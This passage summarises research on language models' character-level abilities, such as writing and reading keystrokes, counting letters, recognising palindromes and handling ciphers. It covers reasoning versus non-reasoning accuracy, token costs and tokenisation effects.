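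| Task | DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4 (no reasoning) | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a text as a series of keystrokes | 86% | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Reconstruct a text from keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Mask private numbers in a text | 54% | 96% | 59% | 98% |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% |

The reasoning models' low scores on ciphers understate how close they came, since their answers were on average 96% similar to the correct text. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 make a fairer comparison than GPT-4 and GPT-5, which differ in far more than reasoning. The improvement required many more tokens. On the keystroke tasks, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 2,100 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 21.

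Newer open models rely less on written reasoning for simple tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks such as giving a word's length, checking whether it contains a letter and recognising palindromes. Without written reasoning, the Qwen3.5 models gave the correct length 70% of the time at 2 billion parameters, 88% at 9 billion and 96% at 27 billion. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did about equally well on the easier tasks with and without reasoning. Reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on palindromes from 95% to 89% when the prompt contained four examples, although it helped when there were none.

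Tokenisation still affects these models. Without reasoning or examples, their accuracy on word length fell from 98% for English words of one token to 46% for words of six or more. Words with more tokens are also longer, so this drop alone doesn't show that the splitting causes the errors. Comparing English words with random strings of the same length controls for this, since tokenisers cut the random strings into smaller pieces. The models did better on the random strings in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a clear difference, apparently because the tokens in familiar words hide more letters.

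Every model in the study did badly when asked to copy out the text between two given character positions in a passage of 200 to 500 words. The best model was right less than 7% of the time. The task requires keeping count over thousands of characters, which is a different problem from knowing how a word is spelt. A model that can run code can avoid the counting by using a short program that does the task exactly.

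Evidence on the leading proprietary models is thinner. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 counted the letters in "strawberry" correctly but made mistakes on slight variations, and that a misspelt "strawberry" with an extra "r" misled Gemini. The researchers chose these examples after a few attempts, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on related problems, such as deciding what makes up the majority of a sequence. Accuracy quickly fell to chance with reasoning switched off but was nearly perfect at every level of reasoning. None of these studies tests letter tasks on the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.
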